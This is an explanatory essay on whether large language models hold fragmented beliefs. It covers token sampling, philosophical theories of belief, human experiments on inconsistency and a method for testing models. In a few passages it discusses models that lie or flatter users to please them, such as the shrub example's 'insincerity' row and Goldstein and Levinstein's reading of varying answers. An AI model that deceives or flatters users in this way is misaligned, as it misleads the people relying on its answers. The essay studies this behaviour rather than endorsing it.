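# Do language models hold fragmented beliefs?

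## How a language model answers, and what it would take for it to believe something

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and everyday errands. The same model can give incompatible replies to the same question, so a reply may not show what the model thinks. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this inconsistency means. The models may have no beliefs, or their beliefs may be divided into separate parts, each active only in some circumstances.

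Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car itself has to be at the car wash, as Jo (2026) points out in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this question. When given a short instruction to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, the model recommended driving in 100 of 100 trials. The experiment then placed the same instruction inside longer prompts of the kind that companies write for finished products. The model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one of these prompts and in 6 of 20 with another.

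In the 6-of-20 condition, automatic scoring found 7 replies that mentioned that the car has to be at the wash, but only 2 of them recommended driving. The other 5 apparently included the relevant fact but gave advice that didn't account for it, though a result from 20 trials and a pattern-matching scorer is weak evidence for a theory. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes Gemini and DeepSeek also recommending a walk of 50 meters, and attributes the error to the stated distance crowding out the unstated requirement.

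Claude presumably has some information about where a car must be for someone to wash it. To decide whether it therefore believes that the person should drive, we need to know something about how the model produces a reply and have some idea of what a belief is.

### From context to answer

A language model contains a neural network, a large structure of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it answers, it can use only its weights and its context, which is all the text it is given, including the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and the question.

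The network uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The first draw might give "David", and once that is in the context, the next might give "Fincher".

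A setting called temperature controls how far the lottery favors the likeliest tokens. If the network gives token $k$ the score $x_k$, the probability of that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one scores one point higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring token about 73% of the time. At 0.25 it does so about 98% of the time, and at 2 about 62%. The user can change these percentages by adjusting the temperature, while the weights and the context stay the same.

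So if a model gives two different answers with its settings unchanged, either the random sampling came out differently or the context was different. In the car wash case, the difference came mostly from the context, since all 100 answers sampled with the short prompt gave the same advice.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the weights get their values in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts the next token in text from websites, books, articles and other sources, often trillions of words in total, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The people who wrote this text contradict one another, so a network that predicts it well has to continue an astronomer's lecture as an astronomer would and a flat-earther's post as a flat-earther would. Pretraining doesn't directly reward the network for having a single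 opinion about the shape of the Earth.

Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and ratings of the model's replies to favor replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The resulting assistant is a persona, a character with its own way of speaking and apparent views, and the same weights can produce other characters on request. Experiments are needed to find out whether post-training also gives the assistant one settled set of opinions.

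As the network processes a context, each layer produces activations, which are temporary numbers that encode what the network has extracted from the text so far. An instance is a model together with one context. Two people talking to Claude at the same time are talking to two instances, which have the same weights but different activations.

### Two accounts of belief

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. People aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given time. Someone who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call a stored belief like this dispositional, and call a belief occurrent when it is active in thought. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest a counterpart in language models, with stored representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. Belief also comes in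 degrees. A person can be nearly certain that Fincher directed *Fight Club* or only fairly confident, and philosophers express that degree of confidence as a number between 0 and 1, called a credence.

Interpretationists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that what a system believes depends on its behavior and not directly on what happens inside it. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs best explain and predict what it does, assuming it is rational. This requires attributing beliefs and desires together. A woman who picks up an umbrella because she wants to stay dry believes that it may rain, but if she wants to return the umbrella to its owner, we can't tell from the same act what she believes about the weather. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy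 one's desires if that thing, and the rest of what one believes, were true.

An interpretationist studying a language model would therefore look for a pattern in its conduct, across many contexts, that a set of beliefs and goals predicts better than anything simpler does. Conduct includes the text a model writes and the work of coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and run programs, and change course when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the state of the code. They also give reasons to hesitate. A user's prompt sets the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and the agent's behavior may come from a mix of competing influences. They worry most that if a slight change of prompt makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see its various actions as means to one set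 of ends.

The car wash example shows why, since no single simple account of what the model believes fits its replies to both prompts. An interpreter who saw only the replies to the short prompt would say the model believes the car has to come along. An interpreter who saw only the replies to the other prompt, none of which were correct, would say the model takes the question to be about moving a person 100 meters.

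Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that beliefs are internal states. To believe that it is raining is to have an internal state that stands for rain, combines with other such states in reasoning, and guides action. Behavior is evidence of belief, but two systems could behave alike while only one of them had the state.

For language models, this makes a philosophical question partly experimental. Goldstein and Levinstein review the conditions that different theories place on representation, and argue that language models meet all of them. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Some theories add that the structure of the representations must mirror the structure of what they represent, and some that a selection process, such as evolution or training, must have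 shaped them for that purpose.

The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the model tracks the board, because a powerful enough probe might compute the board from a list of moves stored in the activations. So the researchers edited the activations as if a piece had changed color, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which showed that the model was using the board information.

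However, Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than with one consistent procedure. If a toy model of a board game represents the board in this piecemeal way, a model of everything people write about may well represent its subjects that way too.

Representing a fact is also not enough for believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models have representations, but they consider it an open question whether the models have beliefs and desires, again in large part because of instability. If an internal state represents a fact but affects behavior under one prompt and not another, it is doubtful at best that the state is a belief. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist has the easier task from here, since researchers can inspect every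 activation in a network, which they cannot do with a brain.

### Are attributions of confidence literally true?

Computer scientists often write that a model is "80% confident" of something. Keeling and Street examine what such statements mean and whether they are true, and conclude that the scientists generally mean them literally. Researchers who want honest models explicitly warn that a model could give well-calibrated figures, so that things it rates at 80% turn out true 80% of the time, merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the researchers think the model has some real level of confidence, which its figures may not match.

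Keeling and Street think it is plausible, but not settled, that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated space from text commands, but so might a good grasp of statistical patterns in language. Probes can be used to predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations contain that information, but not that the model holds it as a belief, let alone with a degree of confidence that a number could express.

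Keeling and Street are most skeptical about measurement. If a researcher asks the model how confident it is, the figure it gives is itself randomly sampled. Asking the original question many times and counting the answers avoids this problem, so that "David Fincher" in 95 replies out of 100 would indicate a confidence of about 95%. But the count depends on temperature and other sampling settings, which can force almost any degree of consistency. Keeling and Street think a researcher can avoid this distortion by sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training. The researcher would still need a reason to think that the frequency of an answer tracks a belief.

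A third method takes the probability that the network gives to the token "Yes" as its credence in a claim. But that probability is about tokens, while beliefs are about the world. "Sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so perhaps the researcher should add their probabilities. "Probably" expresses an attitude of its own, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one credence. The probabilities can also differ between two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ..." Any rule that reads the credence from one wording privileges that wording arbitrarily. Pooling many wordings might help, but someone would first have to explain why the pooled figure should reveal a belief.

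These arguments seem right, but they apply more to exact credences than to plain belief. We can say that a model believes Paris is in France without giving an exact credence.

### Why one answer is not yet a belief

Chance alone can make a single reply a misleading guide to what a model tends to say, even with the newest models. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models interpret satellite records, put 226 questions to each model three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 13 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra on 18, and the much weaker GPT-6 Luna on 100.

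Repeating a question is not enough to show whether a model believes its answer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt, from perturbation stability, which is agreement when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect sampling stability on the short car wash prompt, but it no longer reliably gave the same advice when that prompt was placed inside a longer one.

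Some inconsistency is also compatible with having a mind. In one sample in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who answered the same personality question twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. The figure was 54% for the model Qwen and 99% for Gemma. This doesn't show that Gemma has firmer convictions than people, because sampling settings can easily produce consistency.

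Saying a sentence is also different from asserting it. A person who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, so it sounds absurd to add "but I don't believe that it is." Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, note that the absurdity disappears when the speaker is only reading the words aloud from a worksheet. Much of what language models do is closer to reading aloud, such as writing dialogue, arguing assigned positions and following instructions about what to treat as true. This difference matters for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), whose experiments got models to act on false facts about their own situation. The paper does not call the result belief, because behavior alone could not distinguish believing the facts from going along with them.

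An inconsistent answer does not prove that a model has no belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", even though it was Noah who built the Ark in the story. Those who know the story still believe it was Noah, but the question didn't bring that to mind. Something similar may happen when a model reads "100 meters" and recommends walking.

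A model that gives different answers may still have a single belief, which shows in some contexts and is obscured in others. Goldstein and Levinstein sketch a version of this in which the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe to serve that aim. On this reading, they describe the varying answers as evidence of lying. This fits flattery better than it fits the car wash case, where the bad advice doesn't seem likely to please anyone.

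Goldstein and Levinstein also consider treating each session as a separate agent, so that the instance playing chess has its own beliefs and aims and the instance writing poetry has others. Alternatively, there may be one believer whose beliefs are divided into parts, as the theory of fragmented belief holds of people. Or there may be no beliefs, because nothing in the system qualifies as a believer.

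Depending on which of these is right, the advice to walk was a lie, a slip, a sincere mistake by one instance, or words with no opinion behind them.

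## The philosophical theory of fragmented belief

Philosophers developed the theory of fragmented belief to describe people. One of its founding examples comes from David Lewis's *Logic for equivocators* (1982). Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true if "roughly" means within 20 degrees, as Lewis stipulated.

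In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If a stranger on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points straight across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he tells people that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. He can go on like this for a long time because no ordinary errand requires all three beliefs together.

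### Why a single map does not fit

Philosophers often model belief with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The model represents a person's beliefs as the set of worlds the person hasn't ruled out, and the person believes whatever is true in every world in that set. To predict what someone will do, we ask which action would satisfy their desires in those worlds. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. The model is unified because one map has to account for everything the person says and does on the basis of belief.

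Let $E$ be the worlds in which the street runs east–west, $N$ the worlds in which the tracks run north–south, and $P$ the worlds in which the two are parallel. If Lewis believes all three things, his remaining worlds are

$$E \cap N \cap P = \emptyset$$

Every statement is trivially true in every world of an empty set, so the model would imply that Lewis believes Princeton is on the Moon. We also couldn't use it to predict which way he will point.

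Dropping just one of these beliefs doesn't explain all of Lewis's behavior. Without the belief that the street runs east–west, Lewis's worlds all have the street and the tracks running north–south. That explains why he points along the tracks when he is on the train, but it wrongly predicts that on Nassau Street he will point along the street rather than across it. Dropping the belief about the tracks wrongly predicts that on the train he will point across the tracks. Dropping the belief that the street and the tracks are parallel leaves his walking unexplained.

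Another option is to keep one map and let it contain contradictions. Egan replies, convincingly, that Lewis acts sensibly on one consistent picture of Princeton when he is on the street and on a different one when he is on the train. If he thought his town was geometrically impossible, we would expect him to choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometry, and he does neither.

So Lewis proposed that his beliefs were divided into fragments. His body of belief, in a phrase Egan quotes, "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." One fragment is a set of worlds in which the street and the tracks both run east–west, and he acts on it on Nassau Street. The other is a set in which both run north–south, and he acts on it on the train. Both fragments include the belief that the two are parallel, so he acts on that belief everywhere. The philosopher Seth Yalcin adapts Ramsey's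 image by comparing belief to an atlas from which we choose a map for the occasion.

A full description of a divided believer has to include when he uses each map, as well as the maps themselves. A man who used the north–south map on the street and the east–west map on the train would have the same two maps as Lewis but would point in different directions. Time and place may not be enough to determine which map is in use. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the theory alongside Lewis, described a shrewd chess player who can't put what he knows into words. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while sincerely giving terrible advice to classmates at other boards, so one fragment guides his moves at the same moment that another guides his speech.

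### Deduction, and why a divided mind can work well

Stalnaker also used fragmentation to explain why people fail to notice what follows from their beliefs. The possible-worlds model implies that people believe everything their beliefs entail, because whatever a statement entails is true in every world where the statement is true. For example, a person who believed the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

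People fall short of this. A friend of Egan's was watching a movie when a thunderstorm cut the power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and flipped the switch on the computer. The friend knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but didn't use the two facts together when deciding what to do. On the fragmented picture, the friend had added the outage to the fragment about the television but not to the one about the computer. Deduction, on this view, partly consists of combining information a person already has.

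Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why the problem is hard to solve with a single body of belief, even one that comes in degrees. Suppose a function $q$ gives a person's confidence in each sentence. A sensible person is never more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. In general, if $A$ obviously entails $B$, then $q(A) \le q(B)$. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps from $A_1$ to $A_n$, so

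$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n)$$

Suppose a person must be at least as confident in the conclusion of each easy logical step as in its premise. Over a chain of such steps, they must then be at least as confident in the final theorem as in the starting point, however hard the theorem is to find. A rule meant to require only competence at easy steps therefore requires perfect logic. If the person's confidence is divided into fragments, they can follow the rule for each step when attending to it, even if no single fragment satisfies the rule for all the steps together.

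Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet. Dr. Watson can pay £5 to win £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. One part of the sentence turns out to be true exactly when it is sunny, another exactly when it is windy, and a third exactly when it isn't both. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can reasonably think at first that it might be true. As he attends to each part, he learns how it works, and by the end he gives the sentence a probability of zero and declines the bet. Elga and Rayo call this a toy model. In it, whatever Watson works out spreads at once to every part of his mind, and they expect a more general model would have to limit that spread.

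Egan goes further and argues that a divided mind can be rational. People form some beliefs automatically, by methods that sometimes go wrong. If every such belief fed into everything else, one mistake could spread through all of a person's reasoning. Keeping unreliable beliefs separate from the rest limits the damage. Bringing every belief to mind also takes effort. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need the street plan of New Brunswick, so it makes sense to have only beliefs about Baltimore's streets at hand.

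This doesn't make fragmentation good in itself. If the evidence strongly supports a claim, someone who accepts it in one fragment and has no opinion in another is doing better than someone who uniformly rejects it, but worse than someone who uniformly accepts it. Fragmentation would serve a driver very badly if they could recall New Brunswick only while in Baltimore. *Fragmented Justification* (Pillin, 2026) extends the defense from beliefs to the reasons for them. An author may have good evidence for each claim in a book and also good evidence that the book contains an error. Pillin argues that the author can be justified in believing each claim and also that the book contains an error, since the same evidence can justify a claim relative to one fragment and not relative to another.

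### Access tables

The most exact version of the theory records what information a person can use in each situation, without counting the person's fragments. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) does this with an access table. Each row lists an elicitation condition, which is a situation that presents the person with a choice, and the information immediately available to the person in that situation. This information may be false, and it need not be stored in memory ready-made if the person can produce it quickly.

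Their best example is a word puzzle. Someone asks you for an English word that ends in "mt", and you can't think of one. Then they ask whether "dreamt" is one, and you say yes at once. You already knew the word and how to spell it, so why was the first question hard?

Call the information that "dreamt" is an English word spelled d-r-e-a-m-t $D$. Each row of the table has its own probability function, $P_c$, for its condition $c$. Elga and Rayo's rule is that a person in condition $c$ should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to $P_c$. In its simplest form, that means choosing the act $a$ that maximizes

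$$\sum_w P_c(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $U(a,w)$ is how good the result of the act would be in world $w$. Here is a table for a woman who is stuck on the puzzle, with made-up probabilities.

| Elicitation condition | Information available | $P_c(D)$ | What she says or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks her for a word ending in "mt" | Nothing that picks out a word | 0.02 | Says she can't think of one |
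| Someone asks whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | $D$ | 0.98 | Says yes |
| She has to fill in "_ _ _ _ m t" just after hearing "dreamt" | $D$ | 0.98 | Writes d, r, e, a |
| She is writing about last night's dream | $D$ | 0.98 | Writes "dreamt", correctly spelled |

The last column assumes that in the quiz conditions a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point and silence scores zero. An answer that is right only if $D$ is true then has an expected score of $P_c(D) - (1 - P_c(D))$, or $2P_c(D) - 1$. When she has to come up with a word herself, "dreamt" has an expected score of −0.96 and no other word looks any better to her, so she stays silent. When someone supplies the word, yes has an expected score of 0.96 and no has one of −0.96, so she says yes. She fills in the blanks after hearing the word for the same reason. The account of her dream isn't scored,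 but she wants to spell the word correctly, and the spelling is available to her while she writes.

When she solves the puzzle, the open question gets a new entry. Elga and Rayo doubt that she has learned anything new about English. She could already use the information to write and to answer yes-or-no questions, and now she can also use it to answer the open question.

The 0.02 in the table doesn't mean that she doubts whether "dreamt" is a word, because Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table. They don't think a person believes something just because it appears in one row. As a rough guide, they would say that a person believes something when the table predicts enough of the behavior that people ordinarily associate with believing it. By that standard, she believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt" even while she is stuck.

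Someone might object that we don't need the table, because we can say that she starts to believe it only when she hears the word. Elga and Rayo ask what about her beforehand made the answer come so easily. If the objector replies that she had a memory which only certain questions bring back, then the objector is describing the same conditions in different words.

The table is also useful when a person's information conflicts. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness might pick beardless men and describe bearded ones. Both witnesses can accurately be described as confused about the beard, or as believing both things, but they will make opposite choices at the next lineup. A table that pairs each task with a face shows this difference.

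### Is the information stored in separate places?

An access table doesn't show how a mind produces the pattern, a question Elga and Rayo leave to cognitive science. They compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which has the same listings sorted by number. With an ordinary phone book, you can find a person's number in a moment, but finding out whose number you have could take days. Each book is a single store of information, but access to it is very uneven.

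Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the bolder claim that human memory really consists of separate stores, and that a person can access one without accessing the others. In their view, the mind automatically removes contradictions within a store but can leave them between stores. It normally updates one store at a time, and it may keep copies of the same belief in several. They contrast this with a single web of belief, in which every change spreads until all the beliefs are consistent again.

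The two pictures make opposite predictions. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, people should hold many contradictory beliefs, and irrelevant changes of setting should alter what they recall. A dog that has learned in one room to expect food when a bell rings can unlearn this in a second room, where no food follows the bell. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the unlearning changed only the copy of the belief that was open in the second room.

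Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment in which people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the next message withdrew this. After a ten-minute distraction, 90% of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, for example by blaming the toxic fumes on burning paint. Yet over 90% could recall the correction. They conclude that these people believed both the original message and the correction, and that the question they were asked determined which belief they used.

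This is good evidence that people don't update all their beliefs at once, but weaker evidence that they keep beliefs in separate stores. The correction removed the only obvious cause of the fire without offering another, so some participants may have mentioned the paint because they had no better explanation. A single store with a poor search procedure could also give the same results. Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge in a footnote that they have no idea how to tell bad search from separate storage.

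### An experiment on inconsistent beliefs

In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, a paper in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, Sommer and Lombrozo argue that earlier studies had never directly shown one person holding inconsistent beliefs at the same time. For instance, people give different answers when they guess twice at the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, but a guess isn't obviously a belief. Sommer and Lombrozo set three criteria for showing this directly: the same person should give inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything in between, the answers should plausibly be beliefs rather than guesses, and the person should acknowledge the inconsistency, which helps to rule out a misunderstanding of the question.

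In the first study, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Half of the design used this order, so people answered the question about whales' hair before seeing any hint of the connection. The other half reversed the order, so people had just thought about mammals and hair when they reached that question. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and a set with that answer never counted as inconsistent.

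With the unhelpful order, 20.5% of people contradicted themselves, compared with 8% with the helpful order. The researchers then showed people all three of their answers together and asked if they wanted to change any. People who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to change an answer. About 70% of those who made a change changed an answer that had caused an inconsistency.

The second study, with 274 people, tested whether the contradictions came from misreadings. Each person answered one ordinary set, like those in the first study, and one set with a built-in ambiguity. For example, many people will agree that all ducks lay eggs and then deny that male ducks do, because they took the first question to be about kinds of duck. People gave inconsistent answers to 37.7% of the ambiguous sets and 21.9% of the ordinary ones. Only 8% of those who answered an ambiguous set inconsistently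 blamed their own answers, compared with 42% for the ordinary sets.

Even for the ordinary sets, more than half of the people who contradicted themselves blamed their reading of the question. Only 8% of all participants met every criterion, an estimate Sommer and Lombrozo consider very conservative. That still shows that some people hold inconsistent beliefs about matters in which they have no stake.

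Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments explain this. If fragments correspond to topics, all three questions about whales and mammals should fall in the same fragment, where the contradiction shouldn't survive. If every statement has its own fragment, fragments explain nothing. They prefer a simpler account, on which people check for consistency only among beliefs that come to mind together. An access table can describe that too. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that people learned the facts in different places and so stored them apart. They also predict that people will remove a contradiction once both sides are active, as many did here. But the experiment doesn't favor their explanation over the simpler one.

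### Can fragments be fitted to anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that the theory only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. He considers a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets are inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's. A fragmentationist might propose the law that if Magellan believes something, he will act as if it were true whenever the fragment that contains it is active. Norby can find no account of what it means for a fragment to be active except that the person is disposed to act as if its contents were true. The law then means that Magellan will act as if something is true when he is disposed to act as if it is true.

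Psychologists could discover the conditions under which each belief guides behavior, such as how recently a person used it or whether something nearby reminds them of it. Norby replies that the predictions would then come entirely from these discoveries, and the fragments would add nothing to them.

A more modest claim is that people act on each of their beliefs in at least some circumstances. Norby thinks this is too weak to distinguish belief from other states. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with your description to keep the conversation moving. I am acting in some circumstances as if the tooth were gold, but I don't believe it is.

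A serious objection to the theory is that it can fit any behavior, and Egan, Elga and Rayo all accept that this danger is real. With enough rows, an access table can match any behavior. For the car wash question, we could give Claude one fragment for the short prompt and a new one for each longer prompt. This would fit every answer we had seen, but we couldn't use it to predict the next one. Elga and Rayo say that the conditions should be fine enough to capture most of a person's rational behavior and coarse enough to leave a reasonably systematic description. This is sensible, but a theorist who has already seen the answers can still choose the conditions to suit them.

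The best reply is to fix the conditions in advance and require them to predict new cases. If we propose, before collecting any answers, that the relevant difference is between producing a word and confirming one, we should find many cases like the "dreamt" puzzle. Egan describes a woman who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but immediately confirms that it is Gretl. If people produced names as readily as they confirmed them, the proposed conditions would be wrong. Tests of language models need to do the same, as the next section explains.

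Bendaña and Mandelbaum partly address this by proposing principles for which store a person will open. They suggest that people file what they learn under the place where they learned it. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a particular café should recall it faster after a reminder of the café. If no store matches the situation, the search moves on to other things the person has noticed, then to whichever store was open most recently, and finally to the largest one. They call these principles speculative. The principles could well be wrong, but they can be tested, which is an advantage over a theory that no evidence could refute.

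Even once we know when each belief is active, fragments can still be useful, because they predict which beliefs are active together. Suppose someone asks Lewis, while he is on the train, which way Nassau Street runs. If he is using a map on which the tracks run north–south and the street is parallel to them, he should say north–south. A list of his three separate beliefs would lead us to expect east–west. It would be evidence for a fragment if his answers changed together like this, and evidence against it if they changed one at a time.

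The reply works less well for the gold tooth. I would stop calling the tooth gold if money depended on it. But some real beliefs also guide people only in narrow circumstances, and it is unclear how narrow is too narrow to count as belief. Norby allows that further conditions might separate belief from going along with something, but fragmentation alone doesn't provide them.

### Two rivals

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a different account of people who seem to hold conflicting beliefs. Elga and Rayo retell his example of Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. When she helps hire an office manager, the black applicants don't seem the brightest to her, even if they are. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a certain cluster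 of dispositions to act and react. On his view, Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing the races are equally intelligent and lacks others, so she is in a state of in-between belief, and there is no simple answer to whether she really believes it.

Schwitzgebel's account of in-between belief predicts that Juliet's behavior will be mixed, but it doesn't require the mixture to have any particular structure. Fragmentation requires that her reactions fall into groups, each of which fits a coherent view of the world, and that the same circumstances bring out the same group each time. If her behavior has no such grouping, in-between belief is the better description. The two views can be hard to tell apart in practice, and Egan wonders how different they ultimately are, since a full account of Juliet on Schwitzgebel's view would also have to spell out which dispositions she has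 and when.

Yalcin's own model makes belief relative to questions. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and a person may have a belief relative to one division but not another. The request for a word ending in "mt" and the question about "dreamt" divide the possibilities differently, so the model can accommodate someone who struggles with the first but answers the second quickly. It predicts that beliefs will vary with the question at issue, whereas access tables allow them to vary with anything about the situation, including what the person has to do.

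One of Elga and Rayo's cases casts doubt on this difference. A patient with brain damage that affects her vision can't say what angle a slot is at or turn a card to match it, but when asked to put the card through the slot, she immediately turns it the right way. The question of the slot's angle seems to stay the same while the task changes, so a model based only on the question would predict the same performance each time. Yalcin could reply that putting a card through a slot and reporting the slot's angle raise different questions, and Egan thinks his model can handle cases like the chess player's. But if every new task counts as a new question, Norby's objection applies to Yalcin's model too.

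## How to test whether different answers come from one belief

Suppose a pet owner asks a model whether a certain shrub is poisonous to rabbits, and the model says yes. Someone else asks the same model to plan a garden around a rabbit hutch, and it puts the shrub next to the hutch. Fragmentation could explain this, with one fragment guiding the model's answers about safety and another guiding its garden plans, but at least six other explanations also fit.

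| Explanation | What would be going on | What we should then find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Another draw would have given another answer | The answer varies as much when we repeat one prompt as when we switch between the two |
| Ignorance | The model knows nothing about the shrub and guesses | In both settings, its answers to related questions don't fit together, and trivial changes such as the order of the options can flip them |
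| A different question | The shrub is poisonous, but a rabbit in a closed hutch can't reach it | A well-informed person would also answer differently, and the conflict goes away once both prompts spell out the situation |
| New evidence | The gardener mentioned that the nursery sells a harmless variety | Deleting that detail changes the answer back, and deleting an irrelevant detail doesn't |
| Insincerity | The model believes the shrub is poisonous but includes it because the gardener loves it | The answer changes when we remove the reason to please |
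| A faulty mapping from belief to output | The model thinks the shrub is probably poisonous, but needs near-certainty before it leaves a plant out | Over many plants, the model ranks the dangers in the same order in both settings, and only its cut-off differs |
| Fragmentation | Separate bodies of information guide the safety answers and the garden plans | In each setting the answer is stable and fits what the model infers and does there, but the answers differ between settings |

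Several of these can be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart. A model that knows nothing about the shrub can still answer consistently, for instance by calling every unfamiliar plant poisonous when asked about safety. One check is to ask about related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates whether a model's belief is structured or isolated by testing whether the model gets both the target fact and related facts right. For the shrub, we would ask which part is dangerous and what the symptoms are.

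If the model's beliefs are fragmented, its answers to related questions should change along with the main answer. In the conversation about safety, the model should tell the owner of a rabbit that ate a leaf to call a vet, while in the conversation about the garden it should say the shrub needs no fence. If it puts the shrub by the hutch and then recommends a fence in the same conversation because the leaves are toxic, it probably already had the information and failed to use it when choosing the spot.

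Insincerity is harder to rule out, because a careful liar also gives stable answers and acts in line with them. The best test changes only the incentive. If the model drops the shrub when the gardener has no attachment to it, that is some evidence that it was flattering the gardener. But researchers often don't know what incentives a model has, since its training may have rewarded habits that nobody intended.

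To use any of these signs, we have to assume some standard for how a believer ought to behave. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, thinks this is unavoidable because strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behavior. For example, the model might know the shrub is poisonous and want to get rid of the rabbits.

### Variation within a condition and between conditions

We have to repeat each prompt to rule out random sampling as the cause of different answers. In this invented example, we ask two models about the shrub 20 times directly and 20 times as part of a garden plan, starting a new conversation each time. We then count the replies that treat the shrub as poisonous.

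| | Direct question | Garden plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Model B | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

Anyone who looked only at the totals would say that both models are 50% confident. The variance of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, shows the difference. If we score a "poisonous" reply as 1 and any other reply as 0, and a share $p$ of the replies score 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With equal numbers of replies in each condition $c$, the total splits into two parts:

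$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_c(1-p_c)}_{\text{within conditions}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } (p_c-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between conditions}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the overall share. It is 0.5 for both models, so both have a total variance of 0.25. For Model A, 0.0475 of this is within conditions and 0.2025 is between them, so the condition accounts for 81% of the variance. For Model B, the condition accounts for none of the variance.

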